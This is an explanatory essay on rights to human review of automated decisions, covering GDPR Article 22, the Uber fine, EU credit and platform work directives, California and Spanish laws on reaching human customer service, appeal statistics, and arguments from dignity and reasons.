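The article applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect.

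Companies may take such decisions only in three situations:

1. The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a company that relies on a contract or on consent to make a solely automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not say that the reviewer must be new to the case. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health data. Under Article 12, the company must tell the person within a month what it has done about their request, though it can take two months longer in complex cases. It normally may not charge for handling the request.

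Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people must invoke. The EU's data protection authorities read it as a prohibition in their 2017 guidelines, and the Court of Justice of the European Union took the same view in 2023. A company can therefore break the rule even if nobody objects.

On 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of 824,990,000 euros against Uber. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* attributes the fine to breaches of Article 22 and of the duty to inform drivers. Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) describes it as the second-largest penalty so far under European privacy law. Software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to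 permanent deactivation. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a human should have reviewed these decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed.

### When a score counts as the decision

Uber's case was simpler because no human took part. A loan officer signed the refusal of Ana's loan, and the bank will say that the officer made the decision.

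The Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21 (SCHUFA). A lender had refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving a poor score from the German credit bureau SCHUFA. OQ asked the bureau how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that it merely supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court disagreed, holding that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to OQ, and the lender could not explain it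 because it did not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling makes credit bureaus answerable, but only the lender can grant the loan. Even if someone like OQ successfully challenges a score and the bureau recalculates it, they may still have to apply to the lender again.

Ana's bank runs the scoring model itself, so the gap between two companies does not arise. Her case depends more directly on whether the officer's part was meaningful. The 2017 guidelines require more than "a token review". The person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Several facts would help to settle this:

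- **What the officer saw.** A score beside a recommendation is less than a full file with income, debts and documents.
- **What the officer could do.** If overriding a score requires a manager's approval and a written justification, while confirming it takes one click, the bank has made disagreement costly.
- **How long it took.** Nobody can assess a freelancer's finances in ten seconds.
- **How often officers disagree.** If they confirm 998 of 1,000 recommended refusals, the score looks decisive.

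The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because officers should often agree with an accurate model. It becomes persuasive when the other facts support the same conclusion. The officer who handled Ana's application saw the score next to a recommendation to refuse and considered nothing else. Ana therefore has a good argument that the bank drew strongly on the score and that Article 22 applies.

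Under this test, if the officer had studied the whole file for an hour, the decision would no longer be solely automated, and Ana would lose her right under Article 22 to contest it. Yet the officer would still have read in the file that she owed 6,000 euros. Genuine human involvement makes some errors less likely, but Ana would still need a chance to say that the file is wrong.

### The attempt to recast Article 22

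On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* summarises. A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, with three exceptions. The Commission's text would instead have said that companies may take such decisions in those three situations.

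The Commission also wanted to change the contract exception. The 2017 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a company cannot rely on that exception if it has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. A customer could therefore argue that a bank with loan officers does not need to let a machine decide alone. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

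In February 2026, the first draft from the Council of the EU removed the change to Article 22 of the GDPR. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed this and called the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards against harmful automated decisions, although the network of digital rights groups still wanted the whole package rejected. But some member states asked for a compromise, and in April a second draft reworded the article. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explained that this draft kept "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions".

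In the Council of the EU's compromise draft of 21 May 2026, the article again begins with a person's right not to be subject to automated decisions. The point about contracts moves to the preamble, which says that a company is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

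Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, regrets the move, regarding the contract clarification as the most useful part of the Commission's proposal for Article 22, and notes that a preamble can influence interpretation but does not bind like an article. The May draft would also have the European Data Protection Board, in which the national authorities cooperate, specify the criteria for these decisions. Barczentewicz expects those authorities to read the law strictly.

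Under the May draft, Ana would keep her rights to human intervention, to express her view and to contest the decision, so the dispute matters less to her than it may appear. The change concerns whether the bank may automate her refusal at all. If the clarification survives, banks will find it easier to automate refusals, and more people will depend on challenging them afterwards.

The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that talks on the final text can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. That may take time, since members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Until the institutions agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

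Rijo notes that new provisions replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. Companies there may now generally make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, except where the decisions involve sensitive data.

### Newer rules for credit and work

Three newer laws do not depend on whether a decision was "solely" automated. They cover narrower fields than the GDPR and describe the human's role in more detail.

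| | EU Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) | EU Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) | California's SB 947 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Consumers applying for credit | People working through platforms, such as drivers and couriers | Workers facing discipline or dismissal |
| Trigger | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | An automated system takes or supports the decision | The employer relies primarily on a system's output |
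| Human before the decision | Not required | Must decide on suspending or closing an account | Must corroborate the output |
| Review afterwards | On request | On request, with a written reply within two weeks | A contact person who can give more information |
| Timing | Rules apply from 20 November 2026 | Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law | 1 July 2027 |

#### Credit

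Article 18 of the Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of these for Ana. She can demand an explanation of her assessment, a chance to give her point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. If the bank refuses her the loan, it must also tell her whether it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

Article 18 of the directive sets no deadline for the review and does not require a different reviewer, which leaves much to national law. It also does not entitle Ana to the loan, but a bank that has just looked at proof of repayment will find it awkward to refuse her again because of the same debt.

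#### Platform work

The Platform Work Directive goes furthest. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise and substantiated reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision or pay compensation. It must also act to prevent similar decisions, which can mean changing the system or no longer using it.

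Nearly all of these rules would have helped the Uber drivers. A driver who loses access to the app starts losing income that same day, which is a good reason for the short deadline and for involving a human before the suspension.

#### Dismissal in California

SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, bans employers from disciplining or dismissing workers solely on the basis of an automated system. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written by a law firm for employers shortly before the signing, explains that an employer relying primarily on such a system must have a human corroborate the output. The reviewer can use personnel files, work samples or witness interviews, for instance. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the worker.

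The employer must also tell the worker that it relied primarily on a system, that a human checked the output, and whom to contact. Workers can obtain a description of their data that the system used, and the employer may not retaliate against them for asking. The penalty for a violation can be only $500, but the state's Labor Commissioner can also order remedies such as reinstatement. Some workers under collective agreements are exempt.

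SB 947 thus places its main safeguard before the decision. CDF Labor Law mentions no right to have an employer reconsider a dismissal afterwards. SB 947 also lets the reviewer corroborate an output with the same data that produced it. If a faulty time clock recorded that a worker came in late, a manager who checks those records will corroborate the error, just as the loan officer would confirm Ana's debt. The worker is most likely to know that the clock was wrong, but under SB 947 the reviewer will hear this only if the reviewer asks or the worker objects.

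### How often people appeal

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. Many insurers require doctors to get approval before giving certain treatments, and patients can appeal a refusal. The health policy organisation KFF analysed these requests in Medicare Advantage, the private plans in the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those appealed.

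People with plans bought through the federal insurance marketplace appealed even less often. KFF found that they appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the refusals that were appealed. In a KFF survey the same year, most insured adults with a refused claim did not know that they had a right to appeal. Some people probably also saw no point in appealing, for instance because the sum was small.

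Insurers did not report separately how many of these refusals involved AI, but some certainly relied on software. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that a program at the insurer Cigna flagged claims where the treatment did not match a list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. The program was a simple matching tool, not a learning system, but the case shows that a person's signature on a decision can be weak evidence that they considered it.

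When the pandemic sent many of YouTube's human reviewers home in spring 2020, the company let automated systems remove more videos without a human check and accepted that they would make more mistakes. In the second quarter, the number of appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from about 25% to about 50%. Creators still appealed fewer than 3% of removals. YouTube had also put extra staff on appeals, which may have contributed to the higher success rate, but the greater use of automation is more likely to be the main cause.

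Refusals that nobody appeals probably contain a smaller share of errors than the reversal rate suggests, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The inspector general of the US health department had experts examine a sample of Medicare Advantage refusals from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% of the refused requests for approval met Medicare's rules. That is far below the 81.7% reversal rate, but it still amounts to many patients.

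### What the arithmetic implies

Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 loans and 1,000 of the refusals are wrong. If a tenth of the wrongly refused applicants appeal and 80% of those 100 appeals succeed, the bank corrects 80 wrong refusals and leaves 920 in place.

The number of corrections is W × a × s, where W is the number of wrong refusals, a is the share of them that people appeal, and s is the share of those appeals that succeed. Changing one factor at a time shows where improvement would help most.

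| Change | Wrong refusals | Put right | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 920 |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 1,000 | 160 | 840 |
| Half of the people appeal | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| The bank makes half as many errors | 500 | 40 | 460 |

Perfect reviewers would help only 20 more people. Getting five times as many people to appeal would help 320 more, and clear refusal letters that list the facts and include a simple form might help with that. But halving the errors in the original decisions would leave fewer people with a wrong refusal than any of the other changes, and it would also help people who never open the letter.

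The figures are invented, and the assumption that only a tenth appeal could be too pessimistic for loans. Someone who can see an obvious mistake about a debt has more reason to appeal than someone who suspects that a rule is unfair. A bank might also lose more appeals than it should if it has to reconsider its own mistakes. But the 920 would shrink to a tolerable number only if most people who were wrongly refused appealed, and people came nowhere near that in any of the American examples.

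Challenging a decision takes time, confidence and some skill with documents. A freelance translator who reads contracts for a living is better equipped to do it than someone who speaks little of the bank's language or works two jobs. A system that relies on individual challenges can therefore end up correcting errors mainly for people who were already better off, even if its reviewers treat everyone alike.

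### Whether appeals reveal systematic faults

Defenders of individual rights can reply that counting corrected decisions underestimates what appeals achieve, because one successful appeal can expose a fault that affects many people. Suppose Ana's repaid debt was still on record because the bank imports debts from a register that it updates only once a year. If the reviewer asks how the error arose, the bank can search for everyone whose data came from that register. It might find another 300 wrong refusals and correct them even though nobody appealed. The total number of corrected decisions would rise from 80 to 380, and the next year's applicants would not encounter the fault.

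YouTube's experience supports the reply, since the rise in successful appeals let the company measure how much accuracy it had lost. The Uber case supports it too. According to Xinhua, complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, and the authority then examined several years of the company's practices. But the drivers waited a long time, since the practices dated from 2018 to 2022 and the fine came in 2026. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that three earlier Dutch fines against Uber also remain unresolved.

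Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that successful appeals may not fix a faulty automated system if the organisation running it is unwilling to act on them. From 2015 the government used an automated process to claim back welfare payments. The process spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, which produced false debts for people whose earnings varied. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal found in individual cases that this method could not prove a debt. The government accepted these losses without appealing to a higher level, where a ruling would have become public and bound it in other cases. It kept using the method against other people until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

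Appeals lead to wider corrections only if reviewers record why they changed a decision, someone looks for patterns in those records, and the company has a reason to act on them. The Platform Work Directive gives platforms a reason by requiring them to prevent similar decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR contains no comparable duty, but the GDPR's accuracy principle requires a company that learns its data are wrong to take reasonable steps to correct them.

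Some faults will rarely show up in appeals. If the three-month income rule treats freelancers unfairly, each of them sees only a low but correct income figure. A bank can look for such problems by re-examining a random sample of refusals from scratch, as the American inspector general did. In a sample of 500 from the 10,000 refusals, it should find about 50 errors, including some affecting people who would never have complained. If an outside non-profit finds such a pattern, the people affected can authorise it to bring complaints for them under Article 80 of the GDPR.

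## Reaching a person instead of a machine

To contest the refusal, Ana has to get her proof of repayment to someone at the bank, but the chatbot may be the only contact she can find. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, published by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in October 2022, sets out five non-binding principles. Under the last, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate, and to reach a person who can quickly consider and fix their problems.

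One of the Office's examples was a benefits system in Colorado that required unemployed people to verify their identity with a smartphone. It had no readily available human option, so many people could not get their benefits. The Office cited customer service as an example of good practice because companies used chatbots for simple questions and passed complicated ones to staff. Four years later, California passed a law because many large companies were not doing this.

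The principle combines several things that people call a right to a human, and Ana might want each at a different time. While choosing a loan, she may want to ask an employee what it will cost. Before the bank assesses her, she may want a loan officer to decide without the scoring model. After the refusal, she may want someone to review it, which is part of contesting a decision. A company can offer any of these without the others. The employee who explains interest rates usually cannot approve a loan, and a loan officer who decides without the model may never speak to her.

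In March 2024 the White House budget office instructed federal agencies to apply part of the principle. Where AI affected people's rights, agencies had to let them opt out in favour of a human where practicable. The Trump administration replaced the instruction in April 2025. For high-impact systems, the new version still requires human oversight and a way to appeal, but it drops the opt-out requirement.

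Private companies never had a comparable federal duty. President Biden complained in 2024 about customer service "doom loops", and in 2025 two senators proposed letting callers demand a transfer to a call centre in the United States. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the state's bill, describes the federal efforts as unsuccessful so far.

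### Financial services in the EU

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, for instance on a website. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, customers can get "human intervention" on request before they sign, in the same language as the written information about the contract. According to the preamble, this help must be free and available during business hours. After signing, customers have this right only in justified cases, such as a renewal or serious difficulties.

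In this directive, "human intervention" means a person who explains a product, whereas the GDPR uses the phrase for a person who steps into an automated decision. The legislators wanted customers to understand how a contract would affect their finances, so the employee needs to know the product but does not need the power to grant a loan. The directive doesn't limit how long a customer may have to wait for that employee.

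Member states had to apply these rules from 19 June 2026. Ireland signed its version two weeks late, on 3 July, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026).

The right may not cover Ana's loan. The law firm Arthur Cox (2026) describes the directive as a "safety net" for financial services that lack specific EU rules. If another EU law has its own rules on explaining a financial product, only those rules apply, and the Consumer Credit Directive has such rules. The bank could argue that this also removes the right to a person, since the same article covers both explanations and that right. Ana could reply that talking to a person is a separate right. The Consumer Credit Directive gives her a clearer claim to a human assessment of her creditworthiness, but that does not help if she only wants to ask an employee about repayment periods.

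Customers in other sectors have even less of a right to reach a person. LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025) reports that a European Commission review found consumers had no general right to insist on a human when dealing with a company's chatbot. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would be an obvious place to add such a right, but it is not yet law. For now, someone stuck with an online shop's chatbot depends mainly on national law.

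### Spain and California

Spain's Law 10/2025 (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2025) bans companies from using answering machines or similar tools as their only form of customer service. Companies may use bots, but customers must be able to ask for a person at any point. That person must answer in real time and identify themselves. A dissatisfied customer can ask for a supervisor or a quality department during the same call. If the transfer would take more than three minutes, the company may call back later that working day.

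California's AB 1609, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers fewer companies and gives them more time. A company must let customers ask for a person through commonly understood commands or menu choices and make a good-faith effort to connect them or offer an appointment. It must also try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

| | Directive (EU) 2023/2673 | Spain's Law 10/2025 | California's AB 1609 |
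|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Distance sellers of financial services, unless more specific EU rules apply | Basic services such as energy, transport and post; other large companies | Companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue |
| When customers can ask | Before signing; afterwards in justified cases | At any point in an enquiry or complaint | During business hours |
| Time limit | None | 95% of requests within three minutes on average | Good-faith effort: 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day |
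| If the first person cannot help | No rule | Supervisor or quality department | No rule |
| Fines | Set by member states | Normally 150 to 1 million euros | Up to $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for later ones |
| Applies from | 19 June 2026 | 28 December 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The words "on average" make the Spanish target ambiguous. It could mean that, over a given period, 95% of customers must get through within three minutes. It could also mean that the average wait among those 95% must be under three minutes, in which case many of them could wait longer.

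Spanish companies must measure their performance every year, have an accredited auditor check the figures, publish the results and prove that they complied. However, the measurement and auditing rules do not apply to banks, which follow their own sector's rules first and answer to financial supervisors. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) reports a three-minute target for calls to insurers. If Ana's bank were Spanish, she would have to submit a formal complaint in writing or electronically, not by telephone, and the bank would normally have a month to decide.

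AB 1609 exempts hospitals when they communicate about care or billing, and telephone and water companies that comply with the state regulator's service rules. It also exempts credit bureaus, so someone in Ana's position could not use it to reach a person at the company that holds the wrong record. The bill does not cover free services or require companies without a telephone line to open one. Pharmacies may call back within one business hour instead, although Zbur, the bill's author, told a reporter that a frustrating call to a pharmacy had inspired the bill.

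Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609. A customer who waits for two hours can report the company but cannot sue it under this law.

### How five minutes became fifteen

Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur introduced the bill in January 2026 with a limit of five minutes, according to his office's *Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur Introduces "Right to Human Customer Service" Act*. A district of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents customer service workers, sponsored it. The union argued that chatbots trap people in loops and leave complicated problems unsolved, and that companies were replacing workers with them. The advocacy group TechEquity also supported the bill.

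Business groups objected to the time limits and the cost. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a coalition argued that new employees, language barriers and identity checks all lengthen calls, and that rushed staff could make mistakes or let a fraudster into an account. It also objected to any duty to provide telephone service, arguing that customers can often submit documents more safely online.

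Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Consider 15-Minute Mandate for Reaching a Live Agent* reports that lobbyists at one point asked for a one-hour limit. Zbur settled on 15 minutes and refused to go higher, so that people could finish a call during their lunch break. Amendments on 14 April also raised the limit on each hold from five minutes to 15, and the limit on total hold time from ten minutes to one hour.

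The same amendments required companies only to make a good-faith effort to connect customers in time, which probably weakened the bill more than the extra ten minutes did. In May the Chamber's coalition asked for assurance that companies using "commercially reasonable and practicable" methods would count as acting in good faith, and the final law contains very similar wording. A company with a sensible staffing plan can therefore comply even when a customer waits for 40 minutes.

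The coalition also obtained an exemption for lines used only by businesses or employees and a lower fine for first violations. The legislature dropped an earlier requirement to tell customers how long they would wait. But the definition of customer service includes prospective customers, despite the coalition's request to exclude them. Someone without an account may still fall outside the law, because it uses the account address to determine whether a customer lives in California.

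The coalition's letter contains a good argument for the law it opposed. The coalition wanted the law to exclude prospective customers because they can go to a competitor, while existing customers can get support from only one company. If so, competition puts less pressure on a company to answer its existing customers quickly. That would weaken the coalition's claim that businesses have no incentive to keep people waiting longer than necessary because they do not want dissatisfied customers.

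The writer Cory Doctorow (2026) takes a harsher view of these incentives in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, arguing that companies generally give AI the tasks they do not care about doing well. This claim is too sweeping, since a company may use a bot because it answers simple questions well at three in the morning. It is more plausible for cancellations and refunds, where the company may save money if the customer gives up.

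The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) pointed out that the authorities would have to rely on complaints to enforce the bill, because it did not require companies to record how long customers waited. This was about the five-minute version of the bill, but the final law does not require such records either. Spain's rules are much stronger in this respect.

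The foundation would have preferred a test of whether companies solve customers' problems, by whatever means. This would reward good chatbots, but someone would have to define a solved problem. If a company counts every abandoned chat as solved, a chatbot may score higher by making more customers give up. A time limit is cruder but easier to check if someone keeps the records.

### How many staff the right requires

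Suppose Ana's bank receives 10,000 contacts a day, customers ask for a person in 20% of them, and each conversation with a person takes eight minutes. Those conversations would take 10,000 × 0.2 × 8 = 16,000 minutes, or about 267 hours, a day. The bank would need about 27 people, each working ten hours without a break.

But 27 people are too few, because customers do not call at regular intervals. Call centres often estimate waiting times with a formula known as Erlang C, which assumes that calls arrive at random around a constant average rate and that nobody hangs up. The probability of waiting longer than a time t is

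C × e^(−(N − a)t/h)

Here N is the number of people on duty, a is the workload, measured as the number of people it would keep fully occupied (26.7 in this case), h is the average length of a conversation, and C is the probability that a caller has to wait.

| People on duty | Wait over 3 minutes | Wait over 5 minutes | Wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 82% | 75% | 50% |
| 28 | 44% | 32% | 6% |
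| 29 | 23% | 13% | under 1% |
| 31 | 6% | 2% | under 1% |
| 32 | 3% | 1% | under 1% |

The bank would need 29 people to connect 95% of callers within 15 minutes, 31 to connect them within five minutes (the original Californian limit), and 32 to connect them within three. On the more lenient reading of the Spanish target, 29 would be enough. With steady demand, a much shorter wait therefore requires only a few more employees. The bank would also need extra staff to cover breaks, training and illness.

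Peaks in demand are much more expensive. If 400 customers an hour ask for a person on a Monday morning, instead of the average 200, the bank needs at least 54 people for that hour. So the Reason Foundation's objection that demand fluctuates is stronger than the complaint about a particular number of minutes. AB 1609 largely addresses this objection by allowing appointments, so companies can move conversations to quieter hours. Spanish companies are less able to do this, although a target measured over a period lets them offset a bad morning with better ones.

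The amount of work also depends on the share of customers who ask for a person. If the bank makes the option easier to find and 40% choose it, the work doubles to 533 hours. The extra work gives companies a reason to hide the option, but also to improve the chatbot so that fewer people need it.

AI can also make the human service cheaper. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents, some of whom received suggested replies from an AI tool. Access to the tool increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. With the same gain, the bank's 267 hours would fall to about 232. Less experienced agents benefited most, which partly answers the Chamber's concern about new employees.

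### What customers want

Surveys consistently show that people prefer human customer service to chatbots. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites research by the polling company Ipsos in which 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 85% said they usually needed one to solve their problem. Only 35% said chatbots solved their problems effectively.

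Such figures probably overstate how often people need a human, because people are more likely to remember spending an hour trying to get a refund than getting a shop's opening hours from a bot in ten seconds. Chatbots have also improved since these surveys. The payment company Klarna reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in the first month, and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. But in 2025 its chief executive conceded that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

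The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, of whom 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group said they would wait 11 minutes or more. If their answers are accurate, most people who want a human would give up before California's 15-minute limit, so the appointment may be more useful to them than the limit.

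These surveys do not show how many customers give up without getting help. A company could measure this by giving a random group of customers a prominent button for reaching a person, then comparing how many in each group still had the same problem a week later. Asking customers whether they liked the chatbot would not measure this well.

### How the right fails

A company can offer access to a person and still make it hard to use. It may put the option at the bottom of a help page, or its system may recognise "speak to an agent" but not "I want to complain". Spain addresses the hidden option fairly well by requiring companies to offer a person from the main menu. California accepts any commonly understood command, so a company might comply without displaying a button. An earlier version of AB 1609 required a "clear and conspicuous" feature, but the final text requires only a "simple" one.

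Loops are harder to prohibit. The chatbot asks Ana to describe her problem, offers her an article about credit scores, asks whether it helped and then starts again. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and described complaints from customers caught in such loops. A bot may reasonably ask one question to find the right department. To prevent loops, the bank can act on every request for a person at once and pass on the conversation so far, so that Ana doesn't have to repeat it.

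A person who reaches a human employee may still find that the employee cannot help. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after his grandmother's death, that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. When he complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and promised that the company would update it. Moffatt got his refund only after he won his case before a Canadian tribunal in 2024.

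Neither AB 1609 nor the EU directive requires the employee to have the authority to fix anything. Spain goes further by requiring companies to train their staff, let customers ask for a supervisor and give specific reasons when they reject a complaint, but the supervisor need not have the power to change the result. An employee who sees only the words "application refused" can help Ana little more than the chatbot did. A useful employee would be able to see the recorded debts, accept her proof of repayment and send the case to someone who can reopen the loan decision.

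It may also be unclear whether Ana has reached a person at all. Suppose an employee copies her question into the chatbot and pastes back its answer. A human is formally answering in real time, but Ana gets no human judgment. The bank should let employees depart from suggested answers and give them enough time to do so. It shouldn't ban AI tools, since they can help good employees work faster.

### Opting out in advance

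None of these customer service rules lets Ana keep the scoring model out of her application. She would need a right to opt out before the bank decides.

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, she can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the bank must then stop. She could use this right to end the late-night offers based on her account data. She can also object, on grounds relating to her situation, to other processing that a company justifies by its legitimate interests, but the company may continue if it has compelling reasons. This objection is unlikely to stop the scoring, because a bank that must assess creditworthiness before lending will usually rely on a different legal basis.

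California has a more direct opt-out. Under rules that its privacy agency finalised in 2025, companies must inform people before using automated technology to make significant decisions about them, and must generally let them opt out. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Companies already using the technology for such decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

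The opt-out has a large exception. A company need not offer it if people can appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. The company can therefore offer human review afterwards instead of a human decision at the start, which is worse for people who would never appeal. The American insurance figures suggest that most people would not. Other exceptions cover some decisions about hiring, admissions and the allocation of work. California's privacy law also excludes personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which includes much of the data a bank holds on a loan applicant.

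Even a full right to opt out could work against the people who use it. Suppose loan applicants know their scores. Those with high scores agree to automated assessment, so the bank infers that people who opt out are riskier and asks them for more documents or charges them more. Applicants with middling scores then return to the automated process to avoid this, which makes the remaining group look riskier still. A good borrower whose record contains an error would be stuck in that group.

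The effect may be weaker in practice, because California prohibits companies from retaliating against people who exercise their privacy rights and most applicants do not know their exact score. A bank could also reduce it by offering the same prices and deadlines however it assesses an application. But Ana would have had to opt out before she applied, when she had no reason to suspect that the bank's record of her debts was wrong.

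## Whether people are owed a human decision

The laws that let Ana reach a person leave open whether she would be morally owed a human decision on her loan from the start, even if the bank's model predicted repayment at least as well as its loan officers. If the model were worse, she could demand a more accurate decision, whoever or whatever made it.

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) points out that no machine decides entirely on its own, because people choose its data and goal and maintain it. A right to a human decision must therefore mean that a person judges the particular case, either instead of the machine or after it has produced a result. Huq mostly discusses human judgment after the result, but many of the same arguments apply to a human decision from the start.

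### Dignity

The argument from dignity runs as follows:

1. Anyone who makes a serious decision about people must treat them as persons, and not as objects to be sorted.
2. Only someone who can recognise another as a person can do that.
3. A machine cannot recognise anyone as a person.
4. People are therefore owed a human decision when much is at stake.

The computer scientists Cen and Raghavan (2022) distinguish two ideas of dignity in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*. The first, which they trace to Kant, is that every human being has a worth that nobody can take away. The second is that dignity requires others to recognise and respect what is particular about each individual. The argument above depends on the second idea.

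Huq objects that people do not reliably show each other this respect. In a busy welfare office, an official may rank applicants in minutes, hear their failings and take a dislike to them. An impersonal program might spare them that. Huq mentions that users of the therapy chatbot Woebot find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged".

The objection shows that a human decision can be degrading, but sparing someone contempt is not the same as recognising them as a person. In a good trial, as the philosopher Tasioulas (2024) describes it in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the defendant argues that they kept to the law, the judge answers in terms of the same law, and each treats the other as someone who can understand and act on reasons. Tasioulas thinks this has value even for a defendant who loses.

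A loan officer who confirms a score in ten seconds has not given the applicant an attentive hearing. The argument from dignity therefore supports a hearing before a person who pays attention, especially where the dispute is about right and wrong, but it gives little support to merely requiring a human signature.

### Reasons

Tasioulas considers a proposal to replace appeal judges with AI and builds an argument on the reasons that judges give:

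1. People are owed reasons that justify a decision binding them.
2. Those reasons must be what actually led to the decision.
3. Whoever decides must be able to stand behind the reasons and answer for them.
4. Only a person can do this.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its written opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. Tasioulas thinks this test leaves out how the system reached its result. The system might use statistical patterns to reach a result and then generate a legal justification that played no part in it. In a well-known example, a model told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the picture, a method that may be right most of the time but doesn't depend on any feature of the animal itself.

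Huq disputes that people are owed reasons, since public authorities constantly act without giving any. Courts refuse to hear appeals without explaining why, and legislatures need not justify their statutes. A right to reasons for every official act would paralyse a government, but someone facing prison can still be owed reasons even if someone whose appeal a court declines to hear is not. Huq adds that designers build their reasons into a system before anyone uses it. This is true of the reasons for general rules, such as why the scoring model counts debts, but the model's designer has never considered Ana's case.

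Human judges can also fail a requirement that the stated reasons be the real ones, because they sometimes reach a result first and rationalise it later. Tasioulas replies that a shared human nature helps us to interpret one another, and that a human judge at least could live up to the ideal. This reply offers little to someone whose judge did not. Solove and Matsumi (2023) give a better one in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that flaws in human decisions do not imply that machines would decide better, because deciding about people involves emotional and moral considerations of its own.

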